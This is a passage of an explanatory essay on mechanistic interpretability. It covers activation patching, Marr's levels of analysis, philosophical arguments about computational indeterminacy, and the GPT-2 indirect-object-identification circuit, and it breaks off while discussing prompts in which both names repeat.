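# Levels of explanation in mechanistic interpretability: what functions circuits compute

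## What are circuits, and what are the levels at which they are explained?

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a neural network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. Many of the field's best-known results concern circuits, which are small parts of a network that together produce one particular behaviour, such as continuing a repeated sequence or adding two numbers. After identifying these parts, researchers usually also claim that the circuit runs a certain algorithm, or that one of its internal states represents a certain thing. Experiments show that the parts matter to the behaviour, but these further claims need their own justification. Neuroscientists and philosophers debated similar claims about brains long before researchers made them about language models.

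### Inside a language model

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through many layers of simple arithmetic. It multiplies by numbers called weights, which are set during training and then stay the same for every input. The results of the intermediate steps are called activations, and they depend on the input. A language model is a neural network that continues text. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and starts by looking up a list of numbers for each one. At the end it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a higher score means the token is more likely to come next.

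Most current language models have a design called the transformer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe it as a set of components that share one channel. Each token position carries a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and every component reads from this stream and adds its own result to it. With h for the contents of the stream, and leaving out some rescaling, layer ℓ does two things:

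h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention step consists of several attention heads operating in parallel. For each position, a head assigns weights to that position and every earlier one, combines information from them according to those weights, and writes the result back to the position. Heads therefore move information from one token to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the numbers at each position separately. Because the contributions of the heads and the MLP are added together, a researcher can remove or replace one and let the rest of the computation continue.

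Barez and colleagues represent a model as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. They define a circuit as a part of this graph that contributes to a given behaviour. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka add that it should be the smallest such part.

The induction circuit is a simple example. Given the tokens A B C A B, a model that continues the repeated pattern predicts C. In a two-layer transformer with no MLPs, two kinds of attention head do this. At each position, a previous-token head writes information about the preceding token, so the position of C contains information about B. At the second B, an induction head in the next layer attends mostly to the position that contains information about a preceding B, and raises the score of C. The mechanism is more complicated in larger models, but Barez and colleagues report that the core principle still holds.

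### How researchers find a circuit

In ablation, the crudest method, the researcher replaces a component's activation with zero or with its average over many inputs, and looks at how the output changes. If the model becomes much less likely to predict C when the previous-token head is ablated, the head mattered for that prediction. The drawback of using zero is that the component may never take that value in normal use, in which case some of the damage comes from the unusual value rather than from the lost information.

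An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, avoids much of this by inserting a value that the network itself produced on another input. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka break it into three runs. In the clean run, the model processes an input that it handles correctly, such as A B C A B, and the researcher stores the activations. In the corrupted run, it processes a variant that spoils the prediction, such as A D C A B, which has no earlier B to match. In the patched run, it processes the corrupted input again, but with one activation copied from the clean run. If the researcher copies the output of the previous-token head at the position of C and the score of C recovers, that activation carried the information that the corruption destroyed.

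The exchange also works in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and Barez and colleagues define the size of an effect that way:

effect of S on input x = M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with S replaced)

Here S is the component or set of components, and M is a measure of performance, often the gap between the scores of the right and the wrong token. If the gap is 3.0 normally and 0.5 after the replacement, the effect is 2.5. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether S is enough to restore the behaviour, and copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether S is necessary for it.

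Whole circuits can also be tested for necessity and sufficiency. Barez and colleagues call a circuit necessary if removing it impairs the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour persists when all activations outside the circuit are replaced with those from a corrupted run. Circuits seldom strictly pass both tests, because many behaviours have redundant pathways. An attention head can contribute to a behaviour yet appear unnecessary when another head does the same work.

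Automated searches repeat such tests on a large scale. ACDC, a well-known method, moves backwards from the output through the graph, patches each edge in turn, and deletes the edge if the effect falls below a threshold. A different threshold or order of deletion can leave a different circuit. The researcher also chooses the inputs and the measure M before the search starts, so a circuit is always a circuit for a behaviour the researcher has already specified.

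### Function, algorithm and implementation

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) divides mechanistic interpretability into two phases, finding the circuit and then working out what algorithm it runs. A machine that takes a whole number n and returns the sum of the numbers from 1 to n can illustrate what the second phase adds.

The function this machine computes is the pairing of inputs with outputs: 1 goes with 1, 2 with 3, 3 with 6, and 4 with 10. It does not include the steps for getting from one to the other. One algorithm for the function starts from zero and adds 1, then 2, and so on up to n. For n = 4, its running totals are 1, 3, 6 and 10. Another algorithm uses the formula n(n+1)/2. For n = 4, it adds 1 to get 5, multiplies by 4 to get 20, and halves that to get 10. For n = 100, the first algorithm takes a hundred additions and the formula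 still takes three operations, but both return 5,050.

Inputs and outputs alone can't show whether a machine uses the loop or the formula, though its running time might. Intervening on its intermediate states can. For n = 4, if someone changes the loop's running total from 6 to 7 after the third step, the machine returns 11 instead of 10. A machine that uses the formula never holds a 6 while computing its answer for n = 4, so the same change can't be made. Interchange interventions are useful for finding out which algorithm a network runs because they act on intermediate states, where algorithms for the same function differ.

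Either algorithm can be implemented on a laptop or by a person with pencil and paper. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, gives similar examples of implementations: Python code on a MacBook, C++ on a PC, and a human sorting index cards by hand. In interpretability, "implementation" usually refers to weights and activations, which are one step removed from the hardware because they are numbers that a chip must store and multiply.

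### Marr's three levels

The standard version of this division comes from the neuroscientist David Marr. In *Vision* (1982), he held that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels, which he explained using a supermarket cash register.

The computational level deals with what a device does and why. For Marr's cash register, the "what" is the theory of addition, which holds in any system of numerals. The "why" concerns shopping. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not affect the bill, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and buying an item and returning it should leave the customer's total at zero. These conditions do not quite define addition, although Marr claimed as a theorem that they do. A register that charged the cube root of a³ + b³ for goods priced a and b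 would meet all four, but it would charge about 4.50 for items priced 3 and 4. For whole pennies, addition does follow if one also requires that a one-penny item always raise the bill by a penny. The error does little harm to the example, but it shows that facts about a task narrow down the function only as far as someone has stated them.

The algorithmic level explains how the register adds, including how it represents the inputs and outputs and what steps it follows. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals, and each representation makes some facts easy to see and others hard. For example, it is easy to see whether a number is a power of ten in Arabic numerals, or a power of two in binary. The representation also constrains the steps. Adding the rightmost digits first and carrying works for Arabic numerals but not for Roman ones. Several algorithms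 usually work with the same representation, and they may differ in speed or in their tolerance of errors.

The implementation level describes the physical device that runs the algorithm. A child who adds from right to left may follow the same algorithm as the cash register's transistors, but with different hardware. Marr also mentions a machine built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that plays a standard unbeatable game of noughts and crosses.

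Marr considered the levels only loosely coupled. Hardware influences which algorithms are practical, but a wide choice remains at each level. Later in the book, Marr compares a formula for filtering an image, a piece of retina that he believed roughly carries it out, and a silicon chip built to do the same. All three have the same function when described generally enough.

### Why a function, as well as which

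In *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) argue that Marr's computational level must explain both what function a system computes and why that function suits the task, which depends on the system's surroundings. Marr's text supports this, since he calls the question of why a cash register adds "the other half" of this level. They object to reducing the level to the function computed, as many readers do. *From cacophony to hierarchy*, for instance, equates it with a "behavioural level" of inputs, outputs and goals.

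Their main example is a group of brainstem cells that helps control the eyes. The cells receive signals that encode the eye's velocity and send out signals that encode its position. The function they compute is integration, which adds up velocity over time. Integration is the right function because changes in an eye's actual position are the integral of its velocity, so a network that computed an unrelated function would not move the eye to the right place.

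Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr’s Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, show the dependence on the surroundings more clearly with an example from depth perception. To judge depth, the visual system has to match each element in the left eye's image with its partner in the right eye's. According to Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio, it computes a pairing that satisfies two conditions: no element has more than one partner, and the offset between partners varies smoothly almost everywhere. This finds the correct partners because a point on a surface is in one place at a time and most surfaces are smooth. In a world of spiky objects, the same cells would compute the same pairing, but it would no longer match the images correctly. Shagrir and Bechtel conclude that computational-level explanations of a mechanism's success refer to things outside the mechanism, whereas the algorithmic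 and implementation levels describe what is inside it.

The same is true of the summing machine. The formula n(n+1)/2 also gives the number of handshakes when n+1 people all greet one another once, so a machine that computes it might be used to teach arithmetic or to plan a party, and we can't tell which by looking inside. The purpose of a circuit in a language model likewise depends on the training text and the task of predicting the next token, which researchers don't examine when they ablate the circuit.

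### Other meanings of "level"

"Level" has at least two other meanings in these discussions. It can refer to parts and wholes, since a head belongs to a layer and a layer to a model. Bechtel and Shagrir distinguish these levels of organisation from Marr's levels of analysis. One can ask all of Marr's questions about a single head or about the entire model. "Level" can also mean degree of detail. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that approaches in the field describe neural computation at different scales, from single neurons to circuits. A finer description is not necessarily at a lower level in Marr's sense, since an account of one neuron may still describe the function it computes.

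Even in Marr's sense of levels, writers disagree about where circuit research belongs. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) places its strength at the implementation level, while Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's definition makes algorithms the goal. Both descriptions are fair, because the experiments act on weights and activations but the published conclusions are often about algorithms. Marr saw the same gap in the study of the brain. He assigned recordings from nerve cells mostly to the hardware level and urged "extreme caution" in inferring algorithms from them, particularly before one knows what the system has to compute. Whether the function has to be known first is still disputed.

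### Four claims in one sentence

The natural next word after "Anna and Paul went to the station, and Paul handed the ticket to" is "Anna". To predict it, a model must treat the repeated name differently from the other one. A paper on such a model might report that "these heads detect duplicated names", a sentence that combines four claims.

The statement that certain heads "detect duplicated names" gives a location, since it picks out heads in particular layers. It also implies a causal role, because the model's answer is supposed to depend on what these heads do. The verb "detect" attributes a function to them, which is to respond differently to texts in which a name recurs than to texts in which none does. The phrase "duplicated names" gives their output a content, something in the text that the activation stands for.

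One of these claims can be true while another is false. The heads might respond to any repeated token, not only to names. If names were the only words repeated in the test sentences, every ablation and interchange would give the same result whether the heads detected repeated names or repeated tokens. Even if the heads respond only to repeated names, their output might represent the fact that Paul has appeared before, or the place where he appeared, or it might work more like an instruction not to answer "Paul". The sentence also doesn't specify the algorithm. The heads could detect the same repetitions by comparing each name with all the earlier ones or by keeping a list of names and checking it.

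*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how researchers have moved from asking whether a network encodes a property, to asking whether a component causes a behaviour, to asking which algorithm connects input and output. According to the review, patching addresses the causal question. Circuit analysis addresses the algorithm by combining patching with painstaking manual study of weights and activation patterns, which involves a good deal of human interpretation. Which claims about a circuit does the causal evidence support by itself?

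## Do the causal facts about a circuit settle which function it computes?

A researcher can know how a device responds to every possible input and still have two equally good accounts of which function it computes. Philosophers call this computational indeterminacy. A device has physical or numerical states, such as voltages or activations, while AND is defined over truth values and addition over numbers. An encoding specifies which states represent which values. The function is indeterminate when several encodings fit the same device and yield different functions.

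### One gate, two functions

*The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) starts with an electronic gate that has two inputs and one output. Each voltage is either low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or high (1.0 to 1.5 volts), and the output is high only when both inputs are high. If high counts as 1 and low as 0, the gate computes AND, which returns 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high counts as 0 and low as 1, the gate computes OR, which returns 1 when at least one input is 1.

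| Input voltages | Output voltage | High = 1: AND | High = 0: OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Further measurements of the gate or interventions on it would not favour either function, because both encodings predict the same output voltage in every row. Suppose one input is low and the other is high, and a researcher raises the low one. The output rises from low to high. This is the correct result for AND under one encoding, where the output changes from 0 to 1, and for OR under the other, where it changes from 1 to 0.

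Fresco and colleagues conclude that, except in special cases, a physical system's dynamics do not determine which function it computes. This is a stronger claim than saying that researchers lack evidence. When data underdetermine a theory, one hypothesis may still be true, and a better experiment may reveal it. But there may be no fact about which of the two functions the gate computes.

The special cases involve functions that stay the same when 0 and 1 are swapped in all inputs and outputs. NOT is one of them, since it turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0 under either encoding. A majority vote among three inputs is another, because reversing every vote reverses the result. Logicians call such functions self-dual. Of the 2^(2^n) functions of n binary inputs, 2^(2^(n−1)) are self-dual. For two inputs that is 4 out of 16, and all four ignore one of the inputs. For five inputs it is one in 65,536. Fresco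 and colleagues use these figures to answer the suggestion that only small, uninteresting systems are indeterminate. However, the figures count every function equally, and training does not pick functions at random, so they can't be used to estimate how often the circuits in a real network are indeterminate.

A self-dual function also stays the same when 0 and 1 are swapped only if its inputs and outputs share an encoding. If a high voltage counts as 1 at the input of a NOT gate and as 0 at its output, the gate returns the value it receives. A single encoding is the natural choice for a gate whose output feeds other gates of the same kind. In a neural network, two activations can be on different scales and affect different components, so we have less reason to expect them to share an encoding.

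The problem extends to arithmetic. Suppose a box outputs the sum of two voltages, so that 2 volts and 3 volts give 5. If each voltage v stands for the number v, the box adds. If v stands for 2^v, the inputs are 4 and 8, the output is 32, and the box multiplies. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir point out in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* that slide rules work this way. The user adds two lengths, but the scales are logarithmic, so the result is a product.

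### Grouping the states differently

A device from the philosopher Oron Shagrir makes it harder to maintain that the indeterminacy in these examples is only about names. Its function changes depending on how its voltages are grouped into values, even though higher voltages never count as lower values. *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* (Fresco, Artiga and Wolf, 2024) describes a version with three voltage bands: low (1 to 2 volts), medium (3 to 4) and high (5 to 6). The output is low if both inputs are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise.

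To describe the device as computing a function of 0s and 1s, we have to group the medium band with either the low or the high band. Grouping it with high gives OR, and grouping it with low gives AND. The order of the inputs doesn't affect the output, so six rows cover all the cases.

| Input bands | Output band | Medium and high = 1: OR | Only high = 1: AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
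| low, medium | medium | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, high | medium | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| medium, medium | medium | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| medium, high | medium | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The causal facts exclude some groupings. If low and high both counted as 0 and medium as 1, the inputs 0, 0 would give the output 0 in the row "low, low" but 1 in the row "low, high". The device would then not compute any function of 0s and 1s. So the device's behaviour limits the choice of encoding but leaves more than one candidate.

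Papayannopoulos and colleagues treat the two devices as examples of different phenomena. Functional indeterminacy concerns how physical states are grouped into abstract types. Interpretative indeterminacy concerns what the types stand for once the grouping is fixed. Their own example separates the two more clearly than Shagrir's device, which a sceptic could see as a disguised swap of labels because AND and OR turn into each other when 0 and 1 trade places. Their device also has three bands, but one grouping gives OR and another gives XOR ("exclusive or", which returns 1 when exactly one input is 1), and no swap of labels turns OR into XOR.

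They also argue that looking at the algorithm would not remove the indeterminacy, because different functions always have different algorithms, so a device that fits two functions also fits at least two algorithms. Interventions on a circuit's intermediate states can eliminate many algorithms, but interpreting those states also requires an encoding.

### The same problem inside a network

A neuron that adds two inputs is enough to reproduce the problem in a neural network. Let x₁ and x₂ each be 0 or 1, and let h = x₁ + x₂. Two later units, A and B, receive h. A outputs 1 when h is above 0.5, and B outputs 1 when h is above 1.5. The network's output is A − B.

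| x₁, x₂ | h | A (h > 0.5) | B (h > 1.5) | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Unit A computes OR, unit B computes AND, and the whole network computes XOR. In a network with only unit A, a researcher who found the neuron h by ablation might report an OR neuron. In a network with only unit B, the same neuron with the same weights and activations would look like an AND neuron. It is true in every case that h computes a sum, but this leaves out what the rest of the network uses the sum for.

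Interchange interventions settle part of this question. If a researcher takes the value h = 1 from a run on the input 0, 1 and inserts it into a run on 0, 0, unit A changes from 0 to 1 and unit B stays at 0. Inserting h = 2 turns both units on. The effects on these later units, beyond h itself, show that A groups the value 1 with 2 and that B groups it with 0. The thresholds in this example are unusually sharp. Most units in language models respond by degrees, so a later component might respond weakly to h = 1 and strongly to h = 2. Neither OR nor AND would describe such a component exactly.

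A language model's tokenizer, a program that converts text into tokens and back, fixes the labels on the model's inputs and outputs by linking every input entry and every output score to a particular token. If the entry for "Paris" has the highest score and the software picks it, the word "Paris" appears on the screen, so we can't interpret that output as "London". This fixes the function from sequences of tokens to scores, but it doesn't entirely fix what the tokens stand for. A model that continues "1 + 1 =" with "10" is wrong in decimal notation and right in binary, and only the conventions of the people who wrote and read the text can determine which notation applies.

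Hidden activations have no such labels. Even if the labels of x₁, x₂ and the final output are fixed in the small network above, we can still count unit A's 0 as "true" and its 1 as "false". Unit A then computes NOR, which is true when neither input is 1, instead of OR. The network returns 1 when the inputs are not both 1 and OR is true, or, with A's labels reversed, when the inputs are not both 1 and NOR is false. These two descriptions assign different functions to unit A but predict the same output for every input and every intervention.

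A circuit's inputs and outputs are often hidden activations, as they are for a single attention head. The tokenizer's labels apply to such a circuit only indirectly, through the earlier and later layers.

### Causal structure without labels

One response is to say that the labels were never part of the computation. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, develop this view in the debate on consciousness. If consciousness depends on computation, they argue, it has to depend on an organisation that the system has whatever anyone calls its states. They separate three choices that a description of a system involves:

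- which labels to give the states;
- where to put the system's boundary, which variables to use and which interventions to allow;
- how finely to distinguish the states, which they call the grain.

Ma and Kanai grant that labels depend on the observer, so the same run of voltages can count as Beethoven's Fifth or as stock-market prices. But they argue that a choice of variables, unlike a label, can be empirically wrong, because it may predict effects that interventions fail to produce. They explicitly apply this account to neural networks. Observers may interpret a hidden activation differently, but its influence on later activations remains part of the system's physical organisation.

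On this view, the column of voltages describes what the two-band gate does, and AND and OR are alternative names for it. That is enough for a researcher who only wants to predict the effects of interventions, but someone who asks which function the gate computes learns only that it is one of two. Fresco and colleagues (2021) reject this kind of answer because it is less informative than either hypothesis alone and gives researchers a reason to stop investigating too early. *Computers, meaning, and consciousness* (2025) raises a related objection to the philosopher David Chalmers, who defines computation by the pattern of causes inside a computer. The objection is that this pattern doesn't even determine the mathematics, since it fits both addition and multiplication.

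On the intrinsic view, the system's own dynamics are supposed to determine the grain at which its states are grouped. Ma and Kanai cite effective information as one measure for choosing this grain. It is higher when interventions on a system's states are more informative about what happens next. For a noiseless device, if every combination of inputs is set equally often, the measure equals the entropy of the output, a standard measure of how varied the outputs are. Shagrir's device scores about 0.99 bits with three bands and about 0.81 bits with two, whether the two bands give OR or AND. The measure therefore favours the three-valued description but ranks OR and AND equally.

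The philosophers Joe Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo also favour the finest description, according to Papayannopoulos and colleagues. For the neuron h, that would be the sum with its three values. This answer is reasonable and has the advantage of not changing when someone adds or removes unit B. Dewhurst's version has a serious problem, though, because it identifies a computation by specific physical properties such as voltages. Fresco and colleagues object that an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would then compute different functions.

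On Ma and Kanai's intrinsic view, researchers first have to fix a system's boundary, variables and interventions, and choose the criterion for the grain. The system then has a determinate causal structure relative to those choices. For a circuit, that structure would include the table of responses and the groupings that later units use, but not a reason to call unit A an OR unit rather than a NOR unit with reversed labels.

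### The surrounding mechanism

The interventions on units A and B suggested that a component's surroundings can settle which function it computes when facts about the component alone do not. Gualtiero Piccinini, a leading defender of the mechanistic account of computation, relies on this idea. As Fresco and colleagues report in the 2024 paper, he thinks that swapping labels is something an observer does and that it does not affect how a system works or what it can do. He sees the real task as finding the right grouping, which he does by looking at how the system interacts with its immediate context. In an animal, that context extends as far as the sensory receptors and muscle fibres.

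Research on a locust neuron illustrates how to investigate which function a circuit computes. The neuron helps the locust escape approaching objects, and its firing peaks when an object's image reaches a certain size on the retina. Fabrizio Gabbiani and colleagues asked whether the neuron adds or multiplies two signals, one for the object's angular size and one for its angular velocity. Sums did not fit the recorded firing rates. Further experiments supported a mechanism in which the neuron roughly takes logarithms of its inputs, adds them where its branches meet, and then applies an exponential. Since log a + log b = log(ab), the result is a product. This description is approximate because only the velocity signal shows clear logarithmic compression.

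In the 2021 paper, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf say that the structures before and after the meeting point "tap off" multiplication. They don't think this makes the meeting point itself determinate, because it still supports addition, which other surroundings could use. The experiments settled the question about the whole neuron, where the problem was missing evidence, but its adding part remained indeterminate. By the same reasoning, unit A taps OR off the neuron h and unit B taps off AND, but h alone doesn't have one function rather than the other.

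A circuit's immediate surroundings don't always settle which function it computes. Suppose the output of the three-state device controls a robotic arm, which moves less than 45 degrees when the output is low, between 45 and 90 degrees when it is medium, and further when it is high. If a swing of 60 degrees counts as movement, the device computes OR, and if it doesn't, the device computes AND. We still have to decide how to group the outputs, but now by angle instead of voltage. Piccinini could reply that a system usually performs its "maximal task", the one that uses all its distinct inputs and outputs, which here would be the three-valued function. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf doubt that this holds generally. The arithmetic unit of a computer processor, for example, has more inputs than many of its uses require.

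Considering more of a circuit's surroundings may not settle which function it computes, because the surroundings may be indeterminate too. Shagrir says in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that the indeterminacy can be extended to the entire system. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf accept that the answer may then only be relative: if the surroundings compute f, the component computes g. They say the problem doesn't spread when the surroundings are not themselves computational or when the whole system computes a self-dual function.

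In a language model, unlike in a brain, the circle eventually stops at tokens with fixed labels, which is an advantage. But this still doesn't give every internal state a label, as the two accounts of unit A show. The wider mechanism is most useful for settling which differences between states matter to later components, which researchers can test by patching.

### Purpose

Fresco, Artiga and Wolf propose looking more widely, at what a computation is for. Their teleofunctional account relies on the biological notion of function, in which the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood explains why animals have hearts. We can call this kind of function a purpose, to distinguish it from the function computed.

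They imagine a plankton with two light sensors, each of which can receive no light, dim light or bright light. If neither sensor receives light, the animal drifts. If both receive bright light, it swims upwards, and in every other case it moves sideways. This is Shagrir's device again, with light as inputs and movements as outputs. When the animal is looking for food near the surface, only swimming upwards matters, and that requires bright light at both sensors, so its visual system computes AND. When the animal has to get away from competitors, any movement will do, and light at either sensor causes movement, so the same system computes OR.

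The proposal starts with the system and its nearest effects, and considers more distant purposes only if the nearer facts don't settle the function. In another version of the example, the visual system feeds two components with different activation thresholds, much as h feeds units A and B. If evolution has shaped both components to use the visual system's output and both are active, the visual system works as two gates at once. On this view, one system can have two functions without any puzzle. The account also doesn't rely on what states represent, since a heart has a purpose without representing anything.

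Its main drawback is that physically identical systems can compute different functions. Suppose part of a plankton population moves elsewhere, and the component that used the AND result no longer responds to it. The visual system is physically unchanged but no longer computes anything. Or suppose a copy of an evolved component appears by chance in another plankton. Because the copy has no history of selection, the visual system doesn't yet have the purpose of serving it. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf accept both consequences.

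The second consequence would apply to neural networks if we treated training as a kind of selection, so that a neuron's purpose is to support whatever results led training to preserve it. A network that had the same weights by accident would then compute nothing, even though every experiment on the two networks would have the same outcome. Researchers would also have to study training before they could name a circuit's function, because ablations on the finished model show what a component does now, not why training kept it. It is hard to see why this history should matter for claims about what a model will do next. It matters more for claims that a component malfunctions, because they require a standard for what the component was supposed to do.

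### Content

Shagrir's solution is that content, meaning what a device's states represent, settles which function it computes. He distinguishes implementing a structure from computing a function. The three-state device implements the OR, AND and three-valued structures at once, but it typically computes only one of the corresponding functions. It computes OR if the medium and high outputs both represent movement, and AND if only the high output does. Mark Sprevak also holds a semantic view of this kind.

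Appealing to what the voltages represent would deal with labels as well as groupings, whereas appealing to later thresholds deals only with groupings. If a high voltage represents "true", nobody can turn AND into OR by calling that voltage "false". But something must first determine what the voltage represents, and philosophers disagree about what does. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf say this is why many have tried to explain computation without representation.

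The philosopher Frances Egan regards content as a gloss that researchers add to a computational explanation to connect it with the behaviour they want to explain. Oron Shagrir raises a difficulty for this view, which Egan sets out in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*. If content sometimes determines which function a system computes, and content is a gloss, then the computational description is partly a gloss too. Someone who shares Egan's view of content therefore can't use content to make the function an objective fact about the system.

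In practice, researchers who say that certain heads represent duplicated names usually base this on how the heads respond, which is also their evidence for the function the circuit computes. If they then defend that function by appealing to what the heads represent, their argument is circular. They would need evidence of what the heads represent that doesn't already assume the function, and the responses of a few heads to a set of test sentences can't provide it alone.

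### Scientific judgement

Some philosophers, called pragmatists, accept that the choice of function depends partly on what scientists want to explain. Papayannopoulos and colleagues count Egan and Michael Rescorla among them. A pragmatist can say that h is an OR neuron in a study of unit A and a summing neuron in a study of the whole network, and that neither description is the single correct one.

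Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir (2022), in *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science*, defend a less permissive position. Scientists often have to choose among physical hypotheses that fit the same data. They argue that the methods used to make that choice can also give rational grounds for choosing one computational description, even though the physical dynamics do not determine which one to choose. If they are right, claims about functions can be well supported despite indeterminacy, but that support depends on both the quality of the explanation and the results of interventions.

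The XOR network illustrates how far such reasoning goes. If unit A's 0 counts as "true" while every other unit keeps the usual labels, the description needs a special rule for A, and a researcher may reasonably prefer one rule for the whole network. But suppose someone reverses the labels of x₁, x₂, A and B and leaves the output's labels alone. A then computes AND, B computes OR, and the network still returns 1 when exactly one input is 1. Apart from the change of labels at the output, the new description is as simple as the old one. To choose between them, the researcher has to know which state of x₁ and x₂ counts as 1. If x₁ and x₂ are tokens, the tokenizer and the text provide the answer. Deep inside a language model, x₁ and x₂ would be activations too, and their labels would have to come from an account of what the earlier layers compute.

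## How do researchers decide what a circuit in a language model computes?

Researchers choose the prompts and the measure before they search for a circuit. They then describe the components they find in terms of a task, and this description usually covers more than they tested with those prompts and that measure. Three well-known studies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, show how these choices affect claims about what a circuit computes. The smallest version has only 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, but researchers were still studying it in 2025 and 2026 because they know it so well.

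### A circuit for finding indirect objects

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so the paper calls the task indirect object identification (IOI). The sentences were generated from 15 templates with random names, places and items. In each sentence, the first clause introduces two people, and then one gives something to the other.

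The main measure was the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the other name. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the higher score in 99.3% of them.

To find the heads responsible, the researchers replaced activations with ones from sentences that had the same structure but three different names. These sentences contain no repeated name and no single plausible recipient, so the replacement removes the information about who should get the drink but keeps whatever both kinds of sentence share, such as the fact that a name should come next. Their technique, path patching, is an interchange intervention that changes a head's output only along chosen connections, so they could measure the head's direct effect on a particular later component. Working backwards from the output, they found 26 heads and sorted them into seven classes.

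| Class of heads | Role in the sentence about Mary and John |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Copy information about the first "John" to the position after it |
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", attend to the first and write down its position |
| Induction | Do the same job with the help of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | At the last word, attend to the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
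| Name mover | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Copy the name when the ordinary name movers are out of action |

Wang and colleagues also tested what the heads do more generally. For each name mover, they calculated what the head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they ran the duplicate token heads on random sequences of tokens, the heads still attended strongly to earlier copies of the current token. These heads apparently respond to any repeated token, not just to the repeated names in the prompts.

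Another experiment tested what the signal about repetition contains. The researchers patched in outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads from sentences with altered position information. The logit difference fell at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, it fell less than 8% as much. So the signal mostly encodes where "John" first occurs, rather than the name itself.

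They concluded that the circuit carries out a three-step procedure: identify all the names so far (Mary, John, John), remove any name that occurs more than once (John), and output the name that remains (Mary).

When everything outside the circuit was replaced by averages from the three-name sentences, the logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. A simpler circuit without the negative and backup heads came closer, to within 0.1 of the full model. The larger circuit did better on a test of completeness, which checks whether knocking out the same heads affects the circuit and the model equally. But a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal left the larger circuit and the model as much as 3.09 apart, which suggests that the circuit omits some of what the model uses. The researchers also left the MLPs running, although the model can't do the task without the MLPs after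 the first layer.

### The indirect object or the unrepeated name?

The three-step procedure selects the name that occurs once, with no reference to subjects, objects or giving. In their introduction, Wang and colleagues instead describe the algorithm as predicting the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. Both descriptions give the same answers on the paper's prompts, because the subject is always the repeated name. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), a later study of the circuit, combines the two by defining the answer as the indirect object, "which is the non-repeated name".

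If the prompt is changed to "When Mary and John went to the store, John was handed a drink by", the answer is still "Mary", but now she gives the drink and John receives it. The three-step procedure would get this right, whereas a procedure for finding recipients would return "John". "Indirect object identification" is therefore a good name for the task the researchers set, but their algorithm doesn't depend on which name is the indirect object.

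*Computational Mode*, an undated web guide to interpretability claims, applies Marr's levels to indirect object identification (IOI). It says that a claim at the computational level needs an exact function, a reason why that function suits the task, and an analysis of errors. For IOI, this would include a reason to treat identifying indirect objects as a separate problem from working out who is who in a text. The guide concludes that most published work on IOI describes an algorithm in "computational-level language". This criticism is fair, because the algorithm specifies a function on the original prompts but not why a model of English should compute it.

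One possible reason is that people seldom name the same person twice in a clause. They would write that John gave a drink to himself, not to John. But this is a reason to avoid the subject of the current clause, even if other names have occurred more often. To distinguish avoiding the subject from following the three-step procedure, we need prompts that repeat both names.

### When both names occur twice

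Wang and colleagues tested such prompts by inserting a sentence that mentions Mary again before John gives her the drink. The model then scored "John" above "Mary" in 23.4% of cases, compared with only 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. Repetition therefore affects the model's answer, as the procedure implies. However, when both names are repeated, the procedure removes both and should have no name left to output.

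Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined this case more closely in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They inserted "Mary was happy" before the last clause. In another variant, they also added "Mary sat on a bench", so "Mary" occurred three times. They measured logit differences on 200 prompts of each kind.

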